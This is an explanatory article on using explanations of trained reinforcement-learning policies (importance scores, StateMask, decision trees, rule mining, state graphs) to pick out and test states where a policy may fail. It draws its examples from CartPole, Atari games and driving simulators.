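# Using explanations to find and test states where a trained policy may be unsafe

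## Background: trained policies, episodes and explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent may meet. The policy is usually a neural network, so nobody can tell from its weights where it will act badly. Developers normally judge a policy by its average score over many runs, but a policy can score very well and still fail in situations that those runs seldom reach.

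A tester can look for such failures by reading an explanation of the policy and picking out a set of situations in which the policy looks unsafe. The tester then starts the policy in those situations many times and counts how often it fails. If it fails often, the developers retrain it on those situations and test it again.

### CartPole and the basic terms

This section defines its terms using CartPole, a small simulated task. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The numbers below come from the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the task's page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of simulated reinforcement learning tasks.

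A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In CartPole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The velocities are necessary because a pole leaning 5° to the right needs a different push if it is falling than if it is swinging back up. Many agents receive less than the full state, so *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, distinguishes the state from the observation that reaches the agent. In CartPole the agent receives all four numbers.

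An action is what the agent can do at one step, here a push of fixed force to the left or right. A transition is the move from one state to the next after an action. In general, the next state depends partly on chance, but in CartPole the current state and the push fully determine it. The reward is a number that the agent receives after every step. In CartPole it is always +1, including for the last step.

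An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends when the pole leans more than 12° to either side, when the centre of the cart is more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or when 500 steps have passed. Reaching 500 steps is a success, and Gymnasium reports it separately from the other two endings. A count of failures has to include only those two.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so in CartPole it equals the number of steps and cannot exceed 500. Many training algorithms instead use a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

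The first state of each episode is drawn from the initial-state distribution. CartPole draws each of its four variables uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which covers a very small part of the state space. A position of 0.05 is about 2% of the way to the end of the track, and an angle of 0.05 radians, just under 3°, is about a quarter of the way to the limit. Every ordinary episode therefore begins with the cart almost in the middle and the pole almost upright. The policy may later move far from these starting states, and a reachable state is any state it can get to from an ordinary start.

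One more function comes up constantly in work on explanations. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[return | start in s, take a first, then follow the policy]

Without discounting, Q in CartPole is the expected number of steps left in the episode. Suppose that in some state Q(s, left) is 480 and Q(s, right) is 12. This state is critical because the choice of action greatly affects what follows, and it is critical even if the policy chooses well there. If both values were 12, the state would be bad but not critical, since the choice would hardly matter. A trained agent has at best an estimate of Q, learned from the same experience as the policy, and the estimate may be poor in states that training seldom visited.

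### Unsafe states and the probability of failure

The set of unsafe states, U, contains every state that the safety requirement forbids. In CartPole, these are the states where the cart is more than 2.4 units from the center or the pole is more than 12° from vertical. An episode fails if it enters U.

CartPole is a simple case because the reward stops as soon as the policy enters U, so the policy earns reward only by staying safe. In other tasks, the reward can encourage unsafe behavior. Gross and colleagues imagine an agent that lands a spaceship and hits the ground at high speed because its reward function puts too much weight on landing quickly.

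The failure probability from a state s is the chance that an episode which starts in s, and runs under the policy, enters the unsafe set before its step limit T:

F(s) = P(the state at some step t ≤ T lies in U | start in s, follow the policy)

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines the same quantity from the tester's point of view. The tester chooses the starting condition x but neither sees nor controls Z, all the randomness in the agent and the environment. A run's outcome c(x, Z) is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. F is the probability that c equals 1 for a given x, and its average over the initial-state distribution is the policy's ordinary failure rate.

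When nothing in the system is random, a CartPole policy that always takes its highest-scoring action produces the same episode every time from the same start, so F(s) is either 0 or 1 and repeating the run gives no new information. A tester can instead measure the conditional failure rate of a state region, which is the share of episodes starting there that end in a safety violation. A state region is a set of states that share some conditions on the variables, belong to one cluster, or lie close to one chosen state.

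Some failures happen whatever the policy does. A pole that leans 11.9° and is swinging outward fast will cross the limit at the next step whichever way the cart goes. A failure is avoidable if some other policy would have stayed safe from the same state. If unavoidable failures counted, a tester could produce failures at will by starting every episode in a state where failure is certain.

### Why a high average return can hide failures

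The Farama Foundation sets the threshold for CartPole at a return of 475. A policy can reach that average even if it drops the pole almost at once in one episode out of twenty, as long as it balances the pole for the full 500 steps in the rest.

Averages can also rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that balances the pole for 500 steps in 99 out of 100 episodes and drops it at step 20 in the other has an average return of 495.2. A policy that fails at step 496 in every episode averages 496, so it looks slightly better.

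Test runs may also contain no failures at all. If a policy fails with probability p per episode, the chance that n ordinary episodes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, over 300,000 episodes, and the finished agent still fell about once in 110,000. A test of 1,000 episodes would show no fall about 99% of the time. Failures can also be rare in a task as simple as CartPole. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) could not prove any of six CartPole policies with near-maximal return safe for 200 steps, though one of the six failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts.

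Whether one fall in 110,000 matters depends on how much harm a fall does and on whether the system in use starts from the same states as the system under test. People may set a robot down at angles that the simulator never sampled, and a failure that was rare under the test's initial-state distribution can then be common.

### The procedure, step by step

Imagine a CartPole policy with an average return of 499, and a tester who distrusts it all the same.

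1. Explain the policy. The tester fits a surrogate model, a simpler and readable model that imitates the policy, in this case a decision tree. One branch of the tree reads: if the cart is more than 1.8 units to the right and the pole is within 1° of upright, push right.
2. Choose a region. Pushing the cart towards the near end of the track looks wrong. The conditions on that branch mark out a suspicious region, meaning a state region that an explanation gives reason to think unsafe before any test has confirmed it.
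3. Start episodes there. The tester places the cart and pole in states from the region instead of drawing them from the usual initial-state distribution. This is targeted initialisation.
4. Repeat and count. Many episodes from different states in the region give an estimate of its conditional failure rate, which the tester compares with the rate from ordinary starts.
5. Retrain. If the policy fails often in the region and the failures are avoidable, the developers train it further and let some of the training episodes begin there.
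6. Test again. The tester runs fresh episodes both in the region and from ordinary starts, because retraining can repair one part of a policy and spoil another.

The suspicion in step 2 could easily be wrong. To move the cart left, back towards the middle, without dropping the pole, the policy must first make the pole lean left, which it does with a short push to the right. The push that looked like a mistake may therefore be the start of a correct recovery. An explanation such as the tree can only suggest a fault, so the episodes in step 4 are needed to test whether the fault is real.

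The tree may also misrepresent the policy. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate model matches what the policy does. If the tree's fidelity is low in that region, the policy may not push right there, and the tester would be investigating an error in the tree.

Few published works go through all six steps. Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict failures, use it to choose starting conditions, and count the outcomes. This covers steps 3 and 4 without using an explanation, and they mention retraining as one use for the failures they find. König and colleagues retrain and check again, but they get their regions from a formal verifier.

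### Two fields that meet here

The procedure combines explainable reinforcement learning with software testing. It appears to have no settled name, so readers have to search for related work under both headings.

Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make an agent's behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreement on how to classify them. Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (the whole policy, one sequence of steps, or one action) and how they explain it. Finding faults is one of several purposes of this research. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) recommends explanations that single out important states as an aid to debugging.

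In software testing, a test case is a specific scenario, and an oracle decides whether the outcome was correct. In the CartPole example, each start in the suspicious region is a test case, and the check for entry into U is the oracle. A counterexample is a state or trajectory that violates a stated safety requirement. For *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) found 18 papers to review from 2018 to early 2023, more than half of them from the last year or so of that period. Engineers of autonomous systems had been working on related problems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, lists the tasks of finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The methods it surveys treat the system as a black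 box, so they don't need an explanation of it.

Researchers began borrowing methods across the fields some years ago. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) applies fault localisation, a technique for finding the faulty lines of a program, to policies. The method replaces the policy's action with a default action in some of the states it visits, then scores the states according to which runs pass and which fail. These scores are an explanation that step 1 can use, but the experiments look for the states that matter most to reward, which need not be unsafe. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which comes from the testing side, uses a genetic algorithm to create new test episodes from old ones and a learned classifier to guide the search towards episodes likely to contain a fault. It found significantly more faults than random testing. The textbook *Algorithms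 for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, now covers failure search, failure probability and explainability within one framework.

### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds of explanation can feed the first step.

- A state score is a number for each state that expresses how much depends on the action there, or how dangerous the state is.
- A feature attribution divides the responsibility for one action among the state variables, so that a tester might learn that a push to the left depended almost wholly on the pole's angular velocity.
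- A counterfactual is a changed version of a state in which the policy would have acted differently, for example the same cart and pole with the cart moving a little faster.
- Rules and decision trees state conditions and the action that goes with them, and they may be the policy itself or a surrogate model of it.
- A state graph groups similar states into nodes and draws the transitions between them, which shows how the policy gets from one kind of situation to another.

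Different types of explanation leave the tester with different amounts of work. A branch of a tree or a node of a graph already covers a region, so in step 2 the tester decides which branch or node looks wrong. A score, an attribution or a counterfactual usually applies to a single state, so the tester still has to decide how far the region around that state should extend.

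## Scores that mark a state as important or dangerous

A policy passes through thousands of states during testing, too many to inspect, so testers use a score to rank them and start with the highest. Most scores in the literature measure how much the outcome depends on the choice of action, not how dangerous the state is, and a tester who confuses the two will often inspect the wrong states.

### Scores from the agent's own Q-values

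Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to show people what an agent can do without making them watch hours of play. Their algorithm cuts short clips around the most important states. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and its worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), taken over all actions a

The CartPole state described earlier, with Q-values of 480 and 12, has an importance of 468. In the experiments, the algorithm ran each agent for 50 simulated games, scored the states and kept the five highest-scoring ones, with a minimum spacing between them. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, so the viewer can see how the agent got there and what happened next. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen, which keeps the five clips from being nearly identical.

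Forty people then watched clips of Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 episodes, and picked the agent they would want to play for them. Their odds of picking the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with clips chosen by the score as with random clips. The score seems to select revealing moments, but it covers only step 1 of the procedure, because nobody used the clips to look for unsafe states.

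Amir and Amir point out that their measure is sensitive to the number of actions, because an agent with many options will never consider the worst one. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if

max Q(s,a) − mean Q(s,a) > t

where t is a threshold that the user sets. Their driving policy can change its steering by any amount within a range, so they divide the range into 200 possible actions to compute the score. Suppose 199 of them are worth 10 and one is worth −90. Then I(s) is 100 although almost any action will do, while the gap between best and average is only 0.5. If one action is worth 10 and the other 199 are worth −90, I(s) is again 100 but the gap to the average is 99.5.

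Huang and colleagues also describe a score that needs no Q-values, the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. A state counts as critical when the entropy is low, meaning the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This only works if training rewarded the policy for acting as randomly as the task allows. Otherwise the policy may be almost deterministic everywhere, making every state look critical. Even with such training, they found the Q-value score more reliable.

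A person who knows the task can look through the critical states for mistakes. The policy may treat a harmless state as critical, such as one where the car ahead is still far away, or it may take the wrong action in a state that is critical. Some critical states, such as red lights, may also be missing from the list, which is hard to notice. In a Pong study with 72 people, only wrong actions lowered trust significantly.

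Their main study used two driving policies with similar average crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. The slightly worse policy failed in a few simple traffic scenes that the better one handled. People who saw ten critical states from each policy chose to take control from the worse one significantly more often, but people who saw random states or a minute of ordinary driving did not. Critical states can therefore reveal a difference that is hard to see in average crash rates. This work covers steps 1 and 2, with people judging what looks wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't start episodes in the suspicious states and count crashes. That test would also have required separating avoidable crashes from inevitable ones, since the policy could steer but not brake.

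### StateMask: replacing actions and watching the return

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, do without the agent's Q-values. They interfere with the policy and measure what happens to the return. To do this they train a second network, the mask:

1. Freeze the policy under study, so that only the mask learns.
2. At every step, feed the current state to the mask, which outputs 0 or 1. On 0, the policy's action goes ahead. On 1, a different action, chosen at random, replaces it.
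3. Compare the expected return of the policy with interference, η(masked), with its ordinary expected return, η(original). Training pushes the absolute difference |η(masked) − η(original)| towards zero.
4. Give the mask an extra reward for outputting 1. Without it, the mask could bring the difference to zero by never interfering.
5. Read off the scores. A high probability of interfering means that the action hardly matters in that state. A low probability marks the state as critical.

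In Pong, the mask interferes with the policy when the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, but not when it is approaching. In CartPole, the most critical steps are those where the pole leans far to one side.

The absolute value in step 3 is important for finding faults. Suppose the policy makes a fatal mistake in some state, so that a random action there would raise the return. A mask trained to maximise the return would interfere at that very step and so mark it as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues built this alternative and found that its scores were less faithful for half-trained agents. StateMask penalises a rise in return as much as a fall, so the mistake stays among the critical steps. (Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, a method for retraining from critical states, return to maximising, on the assumption that a random action is never better on average than the policy's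 own.)

To test the scores, Cheng and colleagues replayed recorded episodes up to a stretch of highly ranked steps, took random actions during that stretch, and then let the policy finish. They rated a score as better the more the final reward changed relative to the length of the stretch. StateMask did better than the other methods in all ten games. Cheng and colleagues also attacked a CartPole policy at 10% of its steps. Attacking the steps that StateMask ranked highest cut the average reward by about 128 points, compared with about half a point when they chose steps by the gap between the best and the average Q-value, which is close to Huang and colleagues' measure. For two of the harder games, they attribute the weakness of value-based scores to value functions giving similar values to neighbouring states.

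StateMask can miss important steps because it only requires the total return to stay the same. If random actions gain ten points at one step and lose ten at another, the mask may mark both as unimportant. It also can't detect unsafe behaviour that doesn't lower the reward. The method needs a simulator, because random actions on a real machine could do damage. Cheng and colleagues also retrained policies from the critical steps, but they didn't measure how often the policies failed from those steps.

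A tester who has only recordings can use the method in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023), which trains a network to predict the return from video and then uses a form of masking to identify the critical states.

### Generating states that the agent rates as bad

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generate new states, because a ranking of visited states can't include situations that never came up. They record 10,000 frames from a running agent and train a generative model on them. This network compresses each frame into a short code and rebuilds the frame from it.

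A standard model of this kind blurs small details, and in Pong it tends to leave out the ball. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore give more weight to the pixels that most affect the agent's choice, and they train the model so that the agent responds to a rebuilt frame as it does to the original. When the agent played Pong using only these rebuilt frames, it scored 14, the same as with real frames. With the standard model's frames, it scored −8. The method worked less well for Q*bert, where the score fell from 64 to 31.

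A search then adjusts the code until the resulting frame meets a chosen target. One target is a low Q-value even for the best action, so that every action looks bad. Another is a wide gap between the best and worst Q-values, which is a smoothed version of I(s). A third is a high value for one action, such as braking.

Seaquest is an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface for air. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states where the agent assigned that action a high value. For every action, many of the frames they found showed an almost empty oxygen meter, although going up is the only sensible choice there. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface in time. They ran several episodes and found that suffocation, not collision, was the main cause of death.

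They also built a driving simulator. One agent, trained to drive fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians, gave a high value to braking on some empty roads. Another agent trained among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. For this second agent, frames with a low expected return showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent gave no weight to such collisions. They moved it to a version of the simulator where people walked into the road looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

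The absence of pedestrians from the frames would have been weak evidence without the test in the second simulator, which settled the question. The paper shows sixteen frames of low-valued states. If a tenth of all such states had involved a pedestrian in danger, sixteen random frames would still contain none about 19% of the time.

Both investigations use an explanation to form a suspicion and then test it, which few works on explanation do. However, neither uses targeted initialisation. The Seaquest test used ordinary episodes, the driving test changed how the pedestrians behaved, and no failure rate was reported for either. Also, a generated frame is only a picture, so to start an episode from it, a tester would need to find a matching simulator state, which may not exist.

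### Critical, low-valued, unsafe and unfamiliar

The pedestrian in the road was in danger, yet the agent's estimate of its own return gave no sign of it. Four properties of a state are easy to confuse here:

- A state is **critical** if the choice of action matters much for what follows.
- A state is **low-valued** if even the best action has a low expected return.
- A state is **unsafe** if it lies in the forbidden set U. Testers mostly look for the states that lead there, where F(s) is high.
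- A state is **unfamiliar** if training seldom or never visited anything like it.

Papers use terms such as "important", "dangerous" and "critical" differently. Rupprecht and colleagues call a state critical if a very high or very low reward is possible in it. This definition includes many low-valued states.

A low-valued state can be safe. Some of the low-valued frames from the Atari games showed a moment with no points to score. An unfamiliar state can be safe too. A CartPole policy may still balance the pole when the cart starts 1.5 units from the centre, even if it never started there in training. The driving agent's collisions were unfamiliar and unsafe, but its value estimates for them were apparently not low. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy with a good score but critical states that make no sense will fail somewhere outside its training distribution. They didn't test this,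 though the driving agent fits the pattern.

### What the importance score catches and misses

Suppose an agent loses 100 points if it crashes and can collect about 10 points before then. It goes left or right, whichever has the higher estimated Q-value. The importance score also uses these estimates, which may differ from the true values.

| Estimated Q (left, right) | Importance | True Q (left, right) | What happens |
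|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −90) | 100 | (10, −90) | The policy goes left and stays safe |
| (−100, −100) | 0 | (−100, −100) | The policy crashes either way |
| (10, 9) | 1 | (−90, 9) | The policy goes left and crashes |
| (10, −90) | 100 | (−90, 10) | The policy goes left and crashes |

With correct values of (10, −90), the state is as critical as any in the table, and the policy handles it well. High importance alone is no reason to suspect the policy. Importance-driven testing concentrates on such states because a mistake there would have serious consequences, but a good policy will pass most of these tests.

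At (−100, −100) the importance is zero because the agent will fail whichever action it takes. A search for low-valued states would find this state, but the mistake probably came earlier. In a Connect 4 example from Cheng and colleagues, a half-trained agent lost a game. By the agent's last move, every column led to defeat, and StateMask identified the previous move, when another column would have kept a chance of winning. A tester who finds a hopeless state should go back through the episode to the last point where the choice still mattered.

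Even Q-values of (−100, −100) don't prove that the crash was unavoidable, because Q(s,a) is the expected return when the policy chooses every action after a. A CartPole recovery might take three pushes to the right in a row, when the policy would follow any first push with a push to the left. Both Q-values would then be low, although a better policy could keep the pole up.

The score is unreliable when the Q-values are wrong. With estimates of (10, 9), the state looks unimportant, and a tester who reads only the top of the list never sees it. If the estimates are (10, −90) and the true values are reversed, the state reaches the top but gets the same score as the state the policy handles well. Amir and Amir warn of this problem for weakly trained agents, whose Q-values may not pick out the states that people would consider important.

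StateMask learns from actual returns, so it should do better on both of these states if the policy reaches them during the mask's training. But it also gives a high score to the state where the policy chooses correctly, so the tester still has to judge the action or run the episode to tell a good decision from a bad one.

### From a scored state to a region

Step 3 of the procedure needs a region from which to draw many starts, and clustering the high-scoring states can provide one. Huang and colleagues collected 10,000 steps from each policy, kept the 10% with the highest scores and sorted them into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around shared centres. They showed people the most critical state in each cluster. A tester could instead use a whole cluster as a suspicious region.

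They measured similarity by the output of the network's last hidden layer, not by the raw state variables. The policy therefore represents the states in a cluster similarly, which is useful if one fault affects them all. But if the network fails to distinguish a dangerous state from a harmless one, the two may land in the same cluster. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* uses the opposite order, first grouping states by how the policy moves between them and then picking important states from each group.

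The tester can also take a neighbourhood around one state s*, for instance every state in which each variable i differs from its value in s* by at most εᵢ:

N(s*) = {s : |sᵢ − s*ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i}

Each variable needs its own εᵢ, since in CartPole a change of 0.1 is small for the cart's position but nearly half the limit for the pole's angle. The size of the box also affects the result. If the policy fails only in a small patch, and the box is twice as wide as the patch in all four variables, only one start in sixteen falls inside the patch. The conditional failure rate is then about 6%, even if the policy fails from every state in the patch. A box that is too small tests little more than the original state.

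A box may also contain states the policy could never reach. The states just before and after s* in a recorded episode are reachable, since the policy went through them. The clips in HIGHLIGHTS already include these states, and starting the policy from the earlier ones gives it time to avoid the failure.

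## Rules, decision trees and state graphs that describe whole regions

A tester has to guess less about how far a region extends when using a decision tree, a set of rules or a state graph than when drawing a neighbourhood around one state.

### Boxes from a decision tree

A decision tree sorts states with a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test usually compares one variable with a threshold, for example by checking whether the cart is more than 1.5 units to the right of the centre. The results lead down a branch to a leaf, where the branch ends. A state reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition along the branch, so the states that reach a given leaf fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover the whole state space.

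To fit a tree to the policy's actions, the tester runs the policy and records each state with the action taken there. A learning algorithm then chooses the tree's branching conditions to best separate states with different actions. The resulting tree is a surrogate model that shows what the policy does in each region, but the tester still has to judge whether that is dangerous.

The tester can also fit a tree to outcomes by labelling each recorded state with whether the episode later failed. This tree directly identifies the dangerous boxes, but fitting it requires examples of failure. Ordinary runs of the humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes would provide almost none.

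In an invented example, a tester fits an outcome tree to recorded CartPole episodes. One branch has three conditions, and 57 of the 60 episodes that passed through its leaf failed.

| Variable | Condition in the tree | Bounds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | above 1.5 units | 1.5 to 2.2 units |
| Cart velocity | above 0.4 units per second | 0.4 to 1.5 units per second |
| Pole angle | above 3° to the right | 3° to 9° to the right |
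| Pole angular velocity | none | −60° to 60° per second |

The tree gives three lower bounds and no bounds on angular velocity. The tester takes the missing bounds from the range of values recorded in the leaf, and keeps the starting states some way inside the failure limits so that none is certain to fail at the next step.

In this box, the cart is far to the right and still moving right, and the pole leans to the right. To catch the pole, the policy has to push right, towards the end of the track. The box is therefore a suspicious region, and the tester can start several hundred episodes in it. The 57 failures out of 60 are a biased estimate of the box's failure rate, because the algorithm chose the thresholds to enclose many failures.

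Boxes describe some unsafe regions poorly. Whether the cart can stop in time depends on both its position and its speed, since a faster cart must brake earlier. The boundary between safe and unsafe states therefore slants across the two axes, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of small boxes. The tester can avoid this by giving the tree a variable that combines the two, such as the distance that would remain after braking.

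### STARLA: rules learned from failed episodes

STARLA, the genetic search from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first finds failing episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues then fitted decision trees to find rules that separate these failures from episodes that passed. Their CartPole policy averaged only 124 of a possible 200 steps. They counted a fault only when the cart left the track, and treated a fallen pole as a normal ending.

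Their trees contain no tests on position or angle. Instead, Zolfagharian and colleagues group states by the policy's Q-values. Two states belong to the same abstract state if

⌈Q(s₁,a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂,a) / d⌉ for every action a

The brackets mean rounding up, and d sets how coarse the grouping is. Each episode becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states occurred in it. A branch of the tree is a rule about this list. For example, one CartPole rule classifies an episode as faulty if it includes abstract states 12 and 23 but not 5.

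To find out what the rule meant physically, they took the median of every variable over the recorded states in each abstract state. In abstract states 12 and 23, the cart was close to the right border and the pole leaned strongly to the right. In abstract state 5, the cart was right of centre but still had room to move, and the pole leaned less, so the policy could steady it before the track ran out. The danger of running out of track is much the same as in the invented box.

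The CartPole rules had a median precision of 98.75%, so nearly all the episodes they flagged were faulty, and a median recall of 98.90%, so they flagged nearly all the faulty episodes. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, median precision was 96.25% and median recall was 93%.

These percentages probably overstate how useful the rules are for prediction. The rules classify finished episodes, which include the states just before the crash. The faulty episodes came from the genetic search and the others from random executions of the policy, so the trees may have learned differences between the two sources. Finally, half the episodes in the data were faulty. If one episode in a hundred were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, only about 44% of the flagged episodes would actually be faulty.

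By Zolfagharian and colleagues' own definition, the policy could let the pole fall near the border, although they write that it has no choice but to push right. If a fallen pole also counts as a failure, the policy may already be unable to avoid failing there, and better starting points would be earlier, near or before abstract state 5. They didn't start any episodes from the states in a rule. They suggest that developers use the rules to guide retraining, but they didn't retrain the policy themselves.

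### LEGIBLE: rules that should also hold elsewhere

A tester who has seen no failures can still compare a policy's decisions across equivalent situations. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method for looking for decisions that a policy makes reliably in one situation and checking whether it would do better by making the matching decision in equivalent ones.

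1. Record the policy. They run it for 600 episodes, store each state with the action taken, and divide the range of every numerical variable into intervals, usually ten.
2. Weigh the variables. LIME, a method for explaining single decisions, makes many small changes to a state, observes how the policy responds, and fits a simple model to the responses. The model's weights show which variables count for or against an action. LEGIBLE adds up these weights over many decisions.
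3. Mine the rules. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, builds a rule one condition at a time, normally choosing the condition that best separates the wanted examples from the rest. LEGIBLE multiplies this measure by the weight from LIME, which favours the variables that seem to matter to the policy.
4. Filter the rules. A rule stays only if it agrees with the policy at least 90% of the time and applies in at least 1% of the recorded cases.
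5. Carry the rules over to equivalent situations.
6. Enforce the new rules while the policy runs, and compare the reward with that of ordinary runs.

A positive rule describes when the policy takes an action. One rule from Pac-Man is to go north if there is a pellet to the north, the second ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. Negative rules cover actions that the policy avoids under certain conditions, such as going north when there is a wall to the north. To mine negative rules for an action, LEGIBLE collects the states in which that action has the lowest Q-value.

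Step 5 uses metamorphic relations, which are rules from software testing for how a program's output should change when its input changes in a certain way. For example, if a factorial program returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1. A tester can check this without knowing either correct answer, which helps with policies because the best action in a state is often unknown.

In Pac-Man, the relation is a quarter turn, so a rule against walking north into a wall becomes a rule against walking east into a wall. Each mined rule yields four rules, including the original. In the highway tasks, a rule about one nearby vehicle extends to the others, and a rule for changing to the left lane becomes one for changing to the right. People have to write these relations, and a wrong relation produces wrong rules.

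During an episode, LEGIBLE checks at every step which rules apply. If the positive rules that apply all name the same action, the agent must take it. Otherwise, LEGIBLE blocks the actions that negative rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

If the policy already acts sensibly in all four directions, enforcing the rotated rules changes almost nothing. If enforcing them changes its actions and raises the reward, the policy had been choosing worse actions in some of those situations. The rotated rules then show where the policy failed to apply what it had learned, as described by the original rule. If the rules bring no improvement, the policy may still be unsafe, since the rules may be poor.

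Tappler and colleagues tested policies in six Pac-Man levels and five highway tasks. They enforced each set of rules for 250 episodes in Pac-Man or 100 on the highway, and counted a weakness when the reward was significantly higher than without the rules. They compared LEGIBLE with forcing or blocking random actions, and with random rules that had the same lengths and used the same values as the mined rules. The table gives the share of trials that revealed a weakness.

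| Task | LEGIBLE | Random rules | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Pac-Man levels | 8–16% | 0–4% | 0–2% |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Fast highway | 12% | 20% | 7% |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 9% |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 1% |

The rotations clearly helped in Pac-Man, but in three of the five driving tasks, random rules found more weaknesses. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit those tasks well, or that the policies generalise properly and have faults of another kind. The 5% for the plain highway task is weak evidence by itself, because some useless rules pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance.

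They then combined the successful sets of rules. On the fast highway, this raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, whereas training for twice as long raised it only to 74.3. In the largest Pac-Man level with capsules, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while, the reward rose from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, and longer training didn't help. At the intersection, the reward rose only from 11.5 to 12.7.

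A weakness in this sense is a loss of reward, which isn't necessarily dangerous. One rule that improved play in Pac-Man amounts to not walking into a wall when there is no food that way, and each wasted step loses only one point. LEGIBLE also enforces its rules during ordinary runs and doesn't start episodes in chosen states. A tester could collect the states where a generalised rule applies but the policy acts against it, treat them as a suspicious region, and start episodes there.

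The same idea works well in CartPole, where left and right are mirror images. The mirror image of the invented box has the cart 1.5 to 2.2 units to the left, moving left, with the pole leaning left. If the policy fails from a state in the invented box but stays safe from that state's mirror image, the failure was avoidable, because the pushes it made from the mirror image, with left and right swapped, would have kept the pole up.

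### CAPS: a graph of the policy

With a state graph, a tester who finds a dangerous region can also trace the paths that lead into it.

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) builds such a graph from fewer than 500 recorded steps. It groups the states with CLTree, an algorithm that adds evenly spread artificial points to the recorded ones and fits a decision tree to separate the two. Each part of the tree where recorded states are dense becomes a cluster, and each cluster is a node of the graph. Limiting the tree to fewer levels merges clusters into fewer, larger ones.

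CAPS chooses the height that gives the smallest total of

value error + average action entropy + α × number of clusters

The value error measures how far each cluster's average value is from the value predicted from its successors in the graph. The action entropy is high when the policy takes different actions within one cluster. The last term keeps the graph small enough to read, and α sets its weight.

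The edges carry actions and probabilities. CAPS adapts the counting method from Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*:

P(i → j) = recorded transitions from node i to node j / all recorded transitions from node i

A user first supplies simple statements about the task, such as that the car is moving fast, and CAPS combines them into a label for each node. CAPS also marks nodes as critical using the policy's entropy or the gap between Q-values, much as the scores for single states do. In a user study, people who had a CAPS graph correctly identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method.

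People may understand such a graph well and still find no faults in the policy, because the graph contains only what the policy did in the recording. If a CartPole policy balances the pole for 500 steps, the whole sample would come from part of one successful episode, and no edge would lead to a failure. To find faults, the tester would have to record far more steps or start some episodes in unusual states.

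### xSRL: adding risk to the graph

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, add two numbers to each node of a CAPS graph. They train one network to estimate the future task reward and another to estimate the future cost of safety violations, and average each estimate over the states in the node. The second estimate is

Q_risk(s,a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | start in s, take a first, then follow the policy]

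where c is the safety cost at each step. If a violation costs 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 1, Q_risk is the probability of a violation after action a. It therefore resembles the failure probability F(s), but for one particular first action. Keeping it apart from the task reward means that a state can look profitable and dangerous at once, which a single Q-value would hide.

Shefin and colleagues call a state safety-critical if the policy chooses at least one action there whose Q_risk exceeds a threshold. A state is usually called critical if the choice of action there matters a lot. Their definition excludes such states when the policy handles them safely, and it includes hopeless states, where the choice no longer matters.

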